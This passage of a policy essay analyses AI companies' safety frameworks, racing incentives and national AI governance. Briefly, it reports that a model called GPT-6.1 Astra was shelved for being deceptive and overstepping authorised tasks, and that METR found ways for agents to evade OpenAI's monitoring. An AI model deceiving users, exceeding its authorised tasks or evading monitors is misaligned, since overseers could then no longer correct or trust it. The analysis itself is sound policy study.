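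Low marks are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A better guide to what is feasible is the 54% that a company would score if it copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve. Even that may flatter the industry, since a company far from the frontier can promise a great deal without expecting to have to deliver it. (The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped to write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42. They disclose this.)

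Much of the weakness in these commitments comes from vague wording. Companies write that they "may consider" a pause, or will act "as appropriate," and the researchers scored such phrases lower than firm commitments. Every company scored below 25% for defining its acceptable level of risk in terms outsiders could check. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had followed every step of its policy without asking whether those steps made anyone safer, which is how means-ends decoupling goes unnoticed.

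Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both revisions were weaker in places. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The August version said only that xAI "may" give outside testers and government agencies fuller versions of its publications. It also dropped specific ability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had already exceeded the ones for hacking. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had been AI that sped up AI research to, for example, twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. The revised threshold is acceleration from "historical rates," which is much harder to test.

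Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their documents, so a company with careful staff and a vague policy would score badly. This method can also overrate a company that doesn't keep its promises. xAI, for example, had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides newer grades from seven experts, who reviewed evidence up to June 3, 2026 on companies' conduct as well as their policies. The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and at least one of the graders campaigns for AI regulation, so the grading is likely to be strict.

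| Company | Framework score, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two exercises produced fairly similar rankings, which is mildly reassuring given how different their methods were. Neither measures whether a framework has ever stopped a dangerous release.

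### Why both companies release early

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model that needs three more months of safety work (the numbers are invented). The market is worth 10. If they release at the same time, they split it equally, but if one releases first, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each early release also risks an accident that would bring lawsuits and public anger on the whole industry, at an expected cost of 2 to each company.

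| | B delays | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A releases early** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B delays, A gets 6 by releasing early and 5 by waiting. If B releases early, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by waiting, and the table leaves out the harm to everybody else.

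A promise to wait changes none of these numbers. A binding rule does. Suppose a regulator fines any company 3 for releasing early:

| With a fine of 3 | B delays | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A releases early** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets -2, B gets -2 |

Now waiting is better for A whatever B does. Both companies wait, and neither pays the fine. Any fine above 1 would be enough if the regulator caught every early release, but if it caught only one in ten, the fine would have to be above 10.

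California's SB 53 is roughly this kind of rule. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation, far less than a lead in this market is worth. Because each company writes its own framework, the law also gives company lawyers a reason to avoid binding commitments by writing "may" instead of "will."

Another way to change companies' payoffs is strict liability, under which a developer would pay for the harm its model caused even if it had not been careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work and could curtail open-source development. Strict liability would also deter companies less from risking a catastrophe than from risking smaller harms, because a court cannot collect more than a company owns.

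Mengesha (2026) describes the same problem in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The benefits of caution are spread across society, while the costs fall on whoever slows down. AI companies also do not know where the threshold for disaster lies. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players facing that kind of uncertainty stopped contributing, even though they preferred the cooperative result.

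### Duties that depend on a rival

Several companies' safety frameworks explicitly allow for competition. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to consider how much risk its model added compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it would no longer cover such a model once another company had released one that enabled the same catastrophe.

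OpenAI's clause is stricter. It lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to the risks that other companies' models already pose, but only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other companies'. Two companies bound by this last condition could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other's. But OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met.

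Such clauses have a decent defence. If a rival already sells a model that helps attackers, holding back a similar one protects few people. A clause like this can even discourage a race. If A knows that B will immediately match an early release, A can expect a payoff of 1 from moving first instead of 6, and is better off waiting. This requires B to notice quickly and have a model ready. It also fails if any serious competitor never meant to wait, since that company's release frees all the others from their commitments. DeepSeek and Mistral, for instance, have published no framework.

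Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy removed its promise to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining its reasons at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute criticized the change, saying that what remained was "consideration" of a pause, contingent on competitors, and that the retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board." The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

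Overall, companies now disclose more about risk but make weaker promises to stop, although some revisions have strengthened their commitments. Anthropic's current version, from April 2026, requires a report on the risks of its systems every three to six months, with some outside review. Google DeepMind's version 3.1, also from April 2026, covers some risky uses of a model inside the company. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework when Astra approached the Critical threshold. It began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The breach had given OpenAI a good reason to make its rules stricter, although rewriting them just as a model reaches them looks suspicious.

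Safety frameworks are a reasonable instrument if governments want companies to test their models and publish the results. They are poorly suited to keeping risk below a fixed level, because a company whose framework lets it relax its safeguards when rivals do could comply fully while safeguards declined across the industry.

### Restraint that cost something

The best evidence that the promises work is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on September 28, 2026. The company had planned to launch the model in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

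In this real case, a company chose to delay in the middle of a race, although delaying is the worse choice in the payoff table. OpenAI may have done so because it takes its standards seriously, or because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. Suppose that releasing early reduced a company's own payoff by 4 instead of 2, because the faults would drive away its customers. If B waited, A would get 4 by releasing early and 5 by waiting. If B released early, A would get -1 by following and 0 by waiting. A would therefore wait in either case, even without a promise or a regulator. This kind of self-interest gives much less protection against a model that serves its customers well but also helps one of them attack a hospital.

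The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic probably lost more by refusing to drop its limits on military use.

OpenAI has also added safety monitoring that, Constantin reports, adds about 20% to computing overhead. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, linked the company's new safeguards to the Hugging Face breach and the first signs that Astra might be Critical. The breach happened during internal tests, so a framework built around the release decision would have done little to prevent it. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It admitted that full safety cases, like those in aviation, were still an aspiration.

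Outsiders have gained better access too. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic says it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

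This kind of access has already exposed a fault in how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. METR reported in October 2026 that two researchers had spent three weeks testing the monitoring system and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI says it now monitors all of those runs for its most capable models. This change in behaviour is more useful than another published policy. But the companies invited these evaluators and agreed the terms, and nobody outside the companies can order them to hold back a model because of what the evaluators find.

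Amodei calls his theory of why companies copy each other's good practices the "Race to the Top." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he explains that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Those companies then take an interest in the practice. OpenAI's announcement a month after Anthropic's fits this theory, but the White House accord that both companies signed in September had encouraged similar steps, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government. Amodei also concedes that the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

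Some employees have concluded that the promises are not working. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken," Digital Market Reports recounted. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Two resignations are weak evidence of how common such views are. But both men were probably sincere, since people rarely give up such jobs to make a point they don't believe, and Robinson knew how OpenAI's safety reports were written.

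Their employers were also asking for a slower race. Amodei did so in mid-September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI responded favourably. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Critics can fairly call this inconsistent, but according to the table, companies that sincerely want everyone to wait would also act this way. Earlier in the year, the Future of Life Institute had noted that companies endorsed a pause only if several developers, including Chinese ones, stopped together on terms everyone could verify. None offered to stop first. Sincere and insincere companies would both take this position, so their statements are poor evidence of whether they are sincere.

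### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

The two companies with the highest-scoring frameworks now call for government action as well as voluntary commitments. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing and "more serious and binding regulation," modelled on the rules for aircraft. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the companies, combined with "government interventions that shift incentives."

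In his essay of November 30, Amodei proposed legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may be used to build better AI, and government control over the pace of the most advanced work. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A mandatory wait for every developer is close to the binding rule in the second payoff table if the penalty is large and inspectors can detect a breach.

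He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Many people in the industry similarly argue that restraint by a single company would fail because others would overtake it. The table supports this argument as far as the company's interests go, since a company that waits alone gets 0. For the public, though, if A waits and B doesn't, there is one early release instead of two, which halves the expected harm from accidents. Restraint by one company fails the public only if its rivals then take more risks than they otherwise would, or if the company that held back was the most likely to find a way to make AI safe. Anthropic believes roughly the latter about itself, but outsiders can't easily check this.

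According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. China's own research would continue, so an American slowdown could still narrow the US lead, but by less than if Chinese progress were unaffected.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who had defended the June export order against Anthropic, called the November plan "regulatory capture." In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised a related objection to Amodei's September essay. He agreed that commercial incentives were producing a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit might suit such a company well, since a leader loses less than its pursuers if everyone slows down.

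The details of the companies' proposals are better evidence than their motives. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June framework would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, with a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. A company that wanted a regulator to go easy on it would have little reason to ask for either, though Anthropic could still afford rules like these more easily than a small competitor could.

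OpenAI's June proposal looks more vulnerable to the charge. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that it gave much more detail on overriding state law than on the methods for measuring risk, the thresholds, or the bodies that would carry out the assessments. If Congress passed the more detailed parts first, companies would be free of state rules before anyone had built the federal system to replace them.

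Congress has passed neither plan. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more interest once Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, though the White House may resist. Amodei says Anthropic has meanwhile begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily and hopes to formalise them over time.

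## How common the mismatch is across countries

New York's audits and the Pentagon's penalty drew attention because critics thought something had gone wrong, so a reader who knows only such cases may overestimate how common mismatches are. Since 2025, several researchers have tried to correct for this by scoring many policies the same way, and they have found far more promises than enforceable rules.

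### Promises and follow-through

In early 2026, one analyst scored 21 prominent instruments, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and Anthropic's safety policy, against 29 kinds of risk. An instrument got 0 for a risk it left out, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement such as audits or penalties. The 609 scores averaged 0.64.

The average is low partly because it includes zeros, and a zero is often no fault. A law that dealt perfectly with one of the 29 risks and ignored the rest would average 3/29, or about 0.10. The nonzero scores are more useful. When the analyst grouped the risks into eight categories, 30% of the scores were 1, 10% were 2 and 2% were 3. So when an instrument addressed a category, it combined provisions with enforcement about one time in 20.

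The analyst conceded that the scale doesn't distinguish well-drafted provisions from poor ones, and that a score of 3 reflects an intention to enforce, not successful enforcement. New York's bias-audit law includes both audits and fines, so it could get the top score for addressing discrimination.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) also examined whether governments had acted on their frameworks. Local researchers in 135 countries answered up to 382 questions about government policy and activity between November 2023 and September 2025, and a second team checked their evidence. The researchers found some commitment to responsible AI in 128 of the 135 countries. But when a country had a framework on one of the 17 policy topics, they found evidence that the government was implementing it in only 55% of cases (45% in developing countries).

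Even the 55% figure is based on a loose standard, because a training course counts as implementation. Of the 104 countries with an active framework, 70 had run courses or workshops, but only 28 had set up an independent oversight body and 22 a system for monitoring and evaluation. The figures rely on public evidence, however, so they may miss rules that a ministry enforces without publishing anything about it.

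Coverage also varied a good deal by topic:

| Topic | Countries with a framework |
|---|---|
| Transparency of AI systems | 58% |
| Retraining workers | 53% |
| Children's rights | 41% |
| Protecting workers' rights | 29% |
| Environmental effects | 27% |
| Disclosure of the government's own algorithms | 18% |

We can infer that at least 40% of countries have a framework on transparency but none that requires the government to disclose its own AI systems. If those governments want people to know how AI affects them, the rules omit some of the most important systems, such as those used to decide who gets welfare.

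The index includes one measure of what governments did with AI. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries had used AI in ways that seriously threatened rights, such as biometric surveillance or social scoring. Brazil is one of the 35, although the researchers also praise it as one of only 15 countries with both a policy and government action on buying AI responsibly. They warn that open countries may look worse on this measure because journalists and campaigners there find more cases, and Canada and the Netherlands are both among the 35.

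### Whether the instrument fits the goal

A government can implement a framework fully and still fail if the instrument was wrong for the goal. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, set out to measure how well instruments fit goals. They listed 12 kinds of objective, eight methods of anticipating the future and 10 kinds of instrument, and two coders scored the links between them in national AI strategies from 0 to 3. A pair got a 3 if the strategy mentioned both items close together, explicitly connected them, and explained how the connection worked.

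The paper reports that 95% of strategies had an economic aim and 85% had a strong link between economic competitiveness and research funding. For ethics, 85% had an ethical aim and 68% had a strong link between ethical aims and regulation. The shortfalls are therefore 10 and 17 percentage points. The paper concludes that ethical aims often lack matching instruments, but it describes its sample as "15-20" strategies and lists 20, so the two shortfalls differ by one or two strategies. The 68% figure also cannot be a share of 20, since 13 strategies would be 65% and 14 would be 70%. None of the listed strategies is later than 2021, so all of them predate ChatGPT.

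The paper also reports that countries with better-coordinated governments had better-linked strategies, with a correlation of 0.67. With only 20 countries, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Better-coordinated governments may also just be better at writing strategies.

A bigger problem is that the scores measure how well a government describes the connection between its goals and instruments, which is little help in judging whether the instruments would work. A strategy could score 3 if it promised to prevent discrimination through voluntary workshops and spent a page explaining how. A country with a strict discrimination law could score 0 because its AI strategy never mentioned the law.

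*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence because it codes individual provisions. It covers jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models, including Kenya, Japan and the EU. By the end of July 2026, the researchers had found 101 relevant instruments with 382 provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas. Only 22% of the provisions were binding law, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own.

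Many provisions also lacked something they needed to work. Most of the 136 provisions on testing named a kind of test without defining what counted as passing, so a company could comply fully whatever the result. Requiring differential privacy without specifying the settings has the same fault. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% did not say how anyone would detect a breach. The proportion was higher for absolute bans, at 27 of 39, though many of these are criminal laws that the police can enforce in the ordinary way. Only three of the 27 provisions on reporting incidents set both a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

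Britain's arrangement, in which expert testers cannot act on what they find, is typical. Eleven jurisdictions had a body to evaluate AI, and only the European AI Office had enforcement powers.

### Legal form and practical force

The 22% figure may make governance look weaker than it is. Japan had no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey." Suppliers who want government contracts have an obvious reason to comply. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. A Chilean expert said the national consumer agency only recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, but chatbots on shopping sites there now identify themselves as AI.

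Binding law can also be less useful than the number of provisions suggests. Britain had 12 binding provisions, more than anywhere except the EU and Brazil, but all were in laws on online safety and crime, and none placed a duty on developers of general-purpose models.

It is hard to know how far to adjust the 22% for such cases, because the team interviewed experts on only three countries and had others check its findings in writing for the rest. Many more soft rules may work as Japan's do, or hardly any may. The sample also excludes the United States and China, where companies develop most of the strongest models. The researchers acknowledge that the EU does well partly because they based their categories in part on the AI Act.

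The AI Act has an even larger effect on the global index. Adams and colleagues recorded 76 cases of a country gaining enforceable rules on a topic since their previous edition. Of these, 51 came from the AI Act, which they counted separately for each of 21 EU countries. They treated the Act and two other EU laws as binding on topics including human oversight. That coding can be correct even though nobody has to obey the Act's own requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems until December 2027.

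### Worn-out promises or different meanings

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi blames the weakness of international AI governance partly on the number of declarations, which he compares to money losing value when a central bank prints too much of it. He also compares governments to the boy who cried wolf, except that the dangers they warn about are always real. He argues that people learn to expect nothing because governments keep raising the alarm without acting.

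Floridi accepts soft law, meaning rules without legal force, when it is "iterative" and leads to binding rules, as decades of non-binding privacy principles led to the EU's data protection law. He objects to the rest, which is "substitutive" and takes the place of binding rules. He offers four signs that a text is iterative: an expiry or review date, a timetable for a binding successor, duties for identifiable actors, and some monitoring. A text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive. He puts the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi in this group. The OECD's AI principles arguably fall outside it because OECD members already had a system for reviewing one another's policies.

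The global index fits this account fairly well. Between its two editions, the average number of topics that developing countries covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7, but these countries accounted for only nine of the 76 gains in enforceable rules. An early stage of iterative soft law would show the same pattern. Floridi's example of success took decades, so a couple of years of data cannot show which kind these frameworks are.

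His stronger claim, that each empty declaration weakens the next, is harder to support. He accepts that the claim would be wrong if successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely, but he presents no data on this. He relies partly on studies of people who stop responding to repeated warnings, such as tornado alerts. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit, and its Framework Act of 2025 puts binding duties on AI developers. This shows that a government can sign declarations and still legislate, though one national law doesn't refute an argument about international agreements.

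Declarations can also be useful without leading to law. Floridi classes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics as substitutive, yet Adams and colleagues drew on it for the standards they used to judge 135 governments. Floridi agrees that campaigners can use such texts, but thinks they give the public a false sense of protection. That is plausible, though none of these researchers measured what the public believes.

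Guo and Zhang (2026) argue instead, in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, that similar promises lead to different rules because governments use the same words for different things. They collected policy texts from the EU, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025. For each set, they measured how often other words appeared with "safety" in a sliding 15-word window.

The score for two words is ln(p(xy)/(p(x)·p(y))) divided by −ln p(xy), where p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows containing each word and p(xy) is the share containing both. It is 1 if the words always appear together and 0 if they appear together only as often as expected by chance. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 windows contain "safety," 50 contain "health," and 25 contain both. That is five times the five windows expected by chance, so the score is ln 5 divided by −ln 0.025, or about 0.44.

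The word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the EU (0.52), "robustness" in the United States (0.38) and "stability" in China (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. If so, officials from the three could agree on the wording of a declaration and still regulate different things.

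The American result is very fragile. The window moves one word at a time, so a word that occurs once falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" and the runner-up, "reliability," each appeared in exactly 15 windows in the American texts, so each seems to have occurred only once. The European result rests on many more mentions, but the AI Act's repeated references to "health, safety and fundamental rights" would be enough to produce it. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so some of the contrast comes from the language. The American texts also include President Biden's rescinded order on AI.

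The legal definitions that Schwab and colleagues collected are better evidence for the general idea. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and a model must also meet two other conditions. Both governments could truthfully say that they regulate the most powerful models, but a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside the Korean category and, unless its developer rebutted the presumption, face extra duties in the EU.

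Differences in what countries mean by safety may explain why their rules don't fit together, but not why a government fails to enforce its own. If the EU means product safety and relies on product checks, its policy is coherent, even if it looks strange to policymakers in Beijing. Floridi's argument is about missing enforcement, so it is more relevant to the gap between commitments and implementation. But Guo and Zhang's point is useful to anyone scoring policies from abroad, who may mark a country down for missing a goal it never had.

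### From coded documents to harm

In these studies, commitments are common and enforcement is much rarer. The percentages do not give a rate of mismatch because they measure different things. The 2% is how often instruments backed their provisions with enforcement, the 55% is how often governments acted on their frameworks, and the 22% is the share of provisions that were binding law. The studies' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers were often reading the same documents. Every count except the study of national strategies includes the AI Act.

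Nearly all of this evidence concerns outputs, the rules that governments made. The index also has evidence on implementation, such as whether a government set up an oversight body, but that shows a change in the government's behaviour, not necessarily in any company's. Schwab and colleagues say they did not observe whether anyone files the required incident reports or whether authorities act on them. Coding only the law misses this kind of decoupling, because two countries with identical reporting laws would get the same score even if companies obeyed the law in one and ignored it in the other.

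Adding a count of accidents would not easily solve this. Schwab and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Adams and colleagues cite the same database but put the rise at 46%. Either figure could reflect wider use of AI or more press attention, as well as more dangerous systems. A good reporting law might also raise a country's count by getting people to report incidents.

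To tell whether a rule affects harm, researchers would need incidents per user before and after the rule took effect, and the same figures from similar countries without it. For many countries, nobody collects these figures systematically. Eight of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied had no provision requiring anyone to report a serious incident caused by general-purpose AI.

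## Whether contradictory aims are a defect

The studies that count mismatches treat each one as a fault, as do critics who complain of incoherence. But some politicians deny that safety and speed conflict much, and some scholars think governments and organisations can work better with contradictory aims.

### When safety and deployment help each other

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has argued that the public will adopt only AI it trusts. If so, a government that makes AI safer also helps it spread. Deployment can also make AI safer, because many users will find faults that a small team of testers missed.

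Suppose a fault in a model affects one user in 1,000. A trial with 500 users has a 39% chance of revealing it, and a release to 5,000 users has a 99% chance. If the fault is a wrong answer about train times, releasing the model is a sensible way to find it. But if the fault is that the model will help an attacker shut down a hospital's computers, the developer may learn of it only after an attack.

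The developer must also be able to withdraw the product. Anthropic did this with Fable, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Someone must also notice the fault, which rejected job applicants rarely can.

The argument about trust has a different limit, because a company gains sales from safety work only as far as its customers notice and care, and harm to people who are not customers may cost it nothing. Safety and deployment support each other until another week of testing loses more sales than the added trust brings in. Most disputes about AI rules concern testing beyond that point, where the two goals conflict.

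Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, object to describing value and responsibility as a trade-off. They reason that the two depend on each other, since careless deployment brings penalties and a bad reputation, while excessive caution gives up the benefits. They advise companies to treat the tension as a lasting paradox and manage it, for instance by emphasising each side in turn or setting different rules for different uses.

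That may be good advice for managers, but the mathematics behind it proves very little. The paper formally defines a paradox as, essentially, a case where value and risk are linked and no policy gives both the highest value and the lowest risk. Ordinary trade-offs meet that definition too. The paper also offers a proof that trade-off thinking makes the tension grow, but its formula for the growth rate multiplies terms that cannot be negative, so the tension could never fall, whatever a company did.

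### Balancing goals as ordinary politics

*The Science of "Muddling Through"*, by the political economist Charles Lindblom (1959), is the classic defence of policies that nobody has fully thought through. Lindblom imagined an administrator in charge of inflation policy. The textbook method would be to rank every relevant value, list every possible policy and calculate which policy served the values best. In practice, the administrator would pick a simple goal, such as stable prices, keep a few others in mind and ignore the rest.

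Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, argued that officials find out how much they value each goal only by choosing between specific policies, usually small changes to existing ones. People who disagree about goals can still agree on a policy. Two legislators may support a sales tax for different reasons. Similarly, European politicians who wanted to spread AI and those who wanted protection from it could both vote for the AI Act.

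Lindblom thought it mattered little if each decision-maker ignored important values, as long as someone else took them up. In his example, a president's advisers plan new highways to help defence, traffic and the economy, without considering existing toll roads or the homes in the way. Some of the people affected object in Congress and get the plan changed. Years later, churchmen notice that people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to bring them back to church. Lindblom called this process partisan mutual adjustment and regarded conflict between agencies as a useful part of it.

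One reply is that a government may balance its goals however it likes, but should declare the balance so that others can check it. Lindblom would have objected, because he thought that spelling out values could be "an unnecessary obstruction to agreement on policy." However, a government can disclose the result of a compromise without settling the reasons for it. The hypothetical government with the 30-day review could publish its 78% chance of finding a dangerous ability while legislators still disagreed about whether the time saved was worth the risk.

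Lindblom's process needs this kind of disclosure more than central planning does, because it relies on outsiders to notice what the decision-makers neglected. A toll road owner can see from a highway plan that the business is threatened, but the future victim of a model's hidden ability can't learn of the danger from a secret testing framework. The churchmen could also react years late and still repair the damage, because people who have stopped going to church can start again.

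An undeclared balance between aims is also likely to shift towards whatever is easiest to count, as it did for the hypothetical inspector with a bonus for permits. Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008) quotes the law professor Eric Biber making the same argument about agencies in general.

Lindblom presented his claims about mutual adjustment as hypotheses, and they have had mixed success. *Incrementalism Dead Yet Flourishing* concludes that his critique of comprehensive planning has held up well. His alternative has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, though people in many fields still use its individual rules of thumb. This record is a good reason not to condemn a government merely for failing to rank its goals, but a weaker reason to expect other groups to repair the damage.

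### Talk for one group and action for another

The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson defended what is usually called organised hypocrisy. In *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986), he argued that organisations often depend on groups whose demands they cannot reconcile. They can keep everyone's support by talking to please one group, making decisions to please another, and acting to please a third.

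In one of Brunsson's cases, voters in a Swedish city wanted many large building projects, but the city could afford only one. Before an election, leading politicians ranked a new school first among 44 projects and promised during the campaign to build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked it next to last. The budget a month later left the school out and included four other projects. In the following year, the city carried out only one of the four, a new town hall.

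The city had kept hopes alive for many projects when it had the money for one. Brunsson adds that nobody involved has to be a hypocrite, because the inconsistency can come from compromises or from departments that act independently. British policy since 2024 fits this fairly well. People who wanted regulation got Labour's promise of a binding law, while people who wanted growth got advanced chips and special zones for data centres. The AI Security Institute fits less well, because it does real work for those who wanted regulation.

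Organised hypocrisy may have helped the city government, but the children still had no school. Brunsson conceded that organisations which cultivate inconsistency become "less apt to act but more apt to survive." He also suggested that talking in favour of one course can make it easier to take the opposite one. His example is the most extensive nationalisation of Swedish industry, which took place under a liberal government after 44 years of socialist rule. If he was right, a summit full of warnings about AI could help its hosts deploy AI faster by reassuring people who would otherwise object. People who want safety are also easier to satisfy with talk than investors are, because an investor can see whether a data centre exists, while the public can't easily see whether a model has become less dangerous.

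A more hopeful theory is that hypocrites sometimes come to keep their promises. *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, a paper on corporate social responsibility, argues that a gap between a company's words and its conduct can stimulate improvement. *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) describes how uncertain this is. A company makes a promise simply by announcing it, but the effects depend on how employees, customers and critics respond, which the company does not control. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) warns that staff eventually disengage if managers mainly keep persuading themselves. The rhetoric has to allow disagreement for things to improve.

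These papers are mostly conceptual. Penttilä's *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts* is a case study of how a company's ideals enter its strategy over time, but a single case can't show how often companies realise such ideals.

AI companies' promises provide a small test of the theory. California's SB 53 turned their promise to publish safety frameworks into a duty, though the legislature might have acted without the promise. No legislature did the same for the promises to pause dangerous development, and four leading companies later weakened or dropped theirs. Two examples prove little, but they are what one would expect from Christensen and colleagues' account, since a promise is more likely to bind a company if someone else has the power to enforce it.

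### Several overseers with different aims

Farber and O'Connell (2016) argue in *Agencies as Adversaries* that scholars of government overvalue harmony between agencies. An agency with different aims has a reason to look for and report another agency's mistakes. When the FBI went to court to make Apple hack a mass shooter's iPhone, for example, the Defense Department worried that others could use such techniques against the United States.

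Farber and O'Connell also describe hydroelectric dam licensing, where Congress requires the energy regulator to consult federal and state wildlife agencies and to give reasons if it rejects their advice. A study they cite found that the wildlife agencies often took part and affected the outcomes. This shows that a second agency can influence a decision, but not how the fish were affected. Similarly, New York's State Comptroller found potential violations of the hiring law that the city had missed.

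In the invented example, a 30-day review by slow testers finds a dangerous ability 78% of the time. Two independent teams working in parallel would both miss it only about 5% of the time, so the government could keep its promise of 95% without any extra delay. But if 15% of dangerous abilities escape every known test, and each team still finds 78% on its own, the two together find only about 84%. A second team helps most when it looks for different things, which a team with a different aim is more likely to do.

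Farber and O'Connell mention the political scientist Michael Ting's related finding that agencies shirk more when several share the legislature's objectives. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make a nuclear site less secure. The guards may all share a weakness, each may leave the work to the others, or managers may take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three effects. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, answers that planners should take such effects seriously, but that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit.

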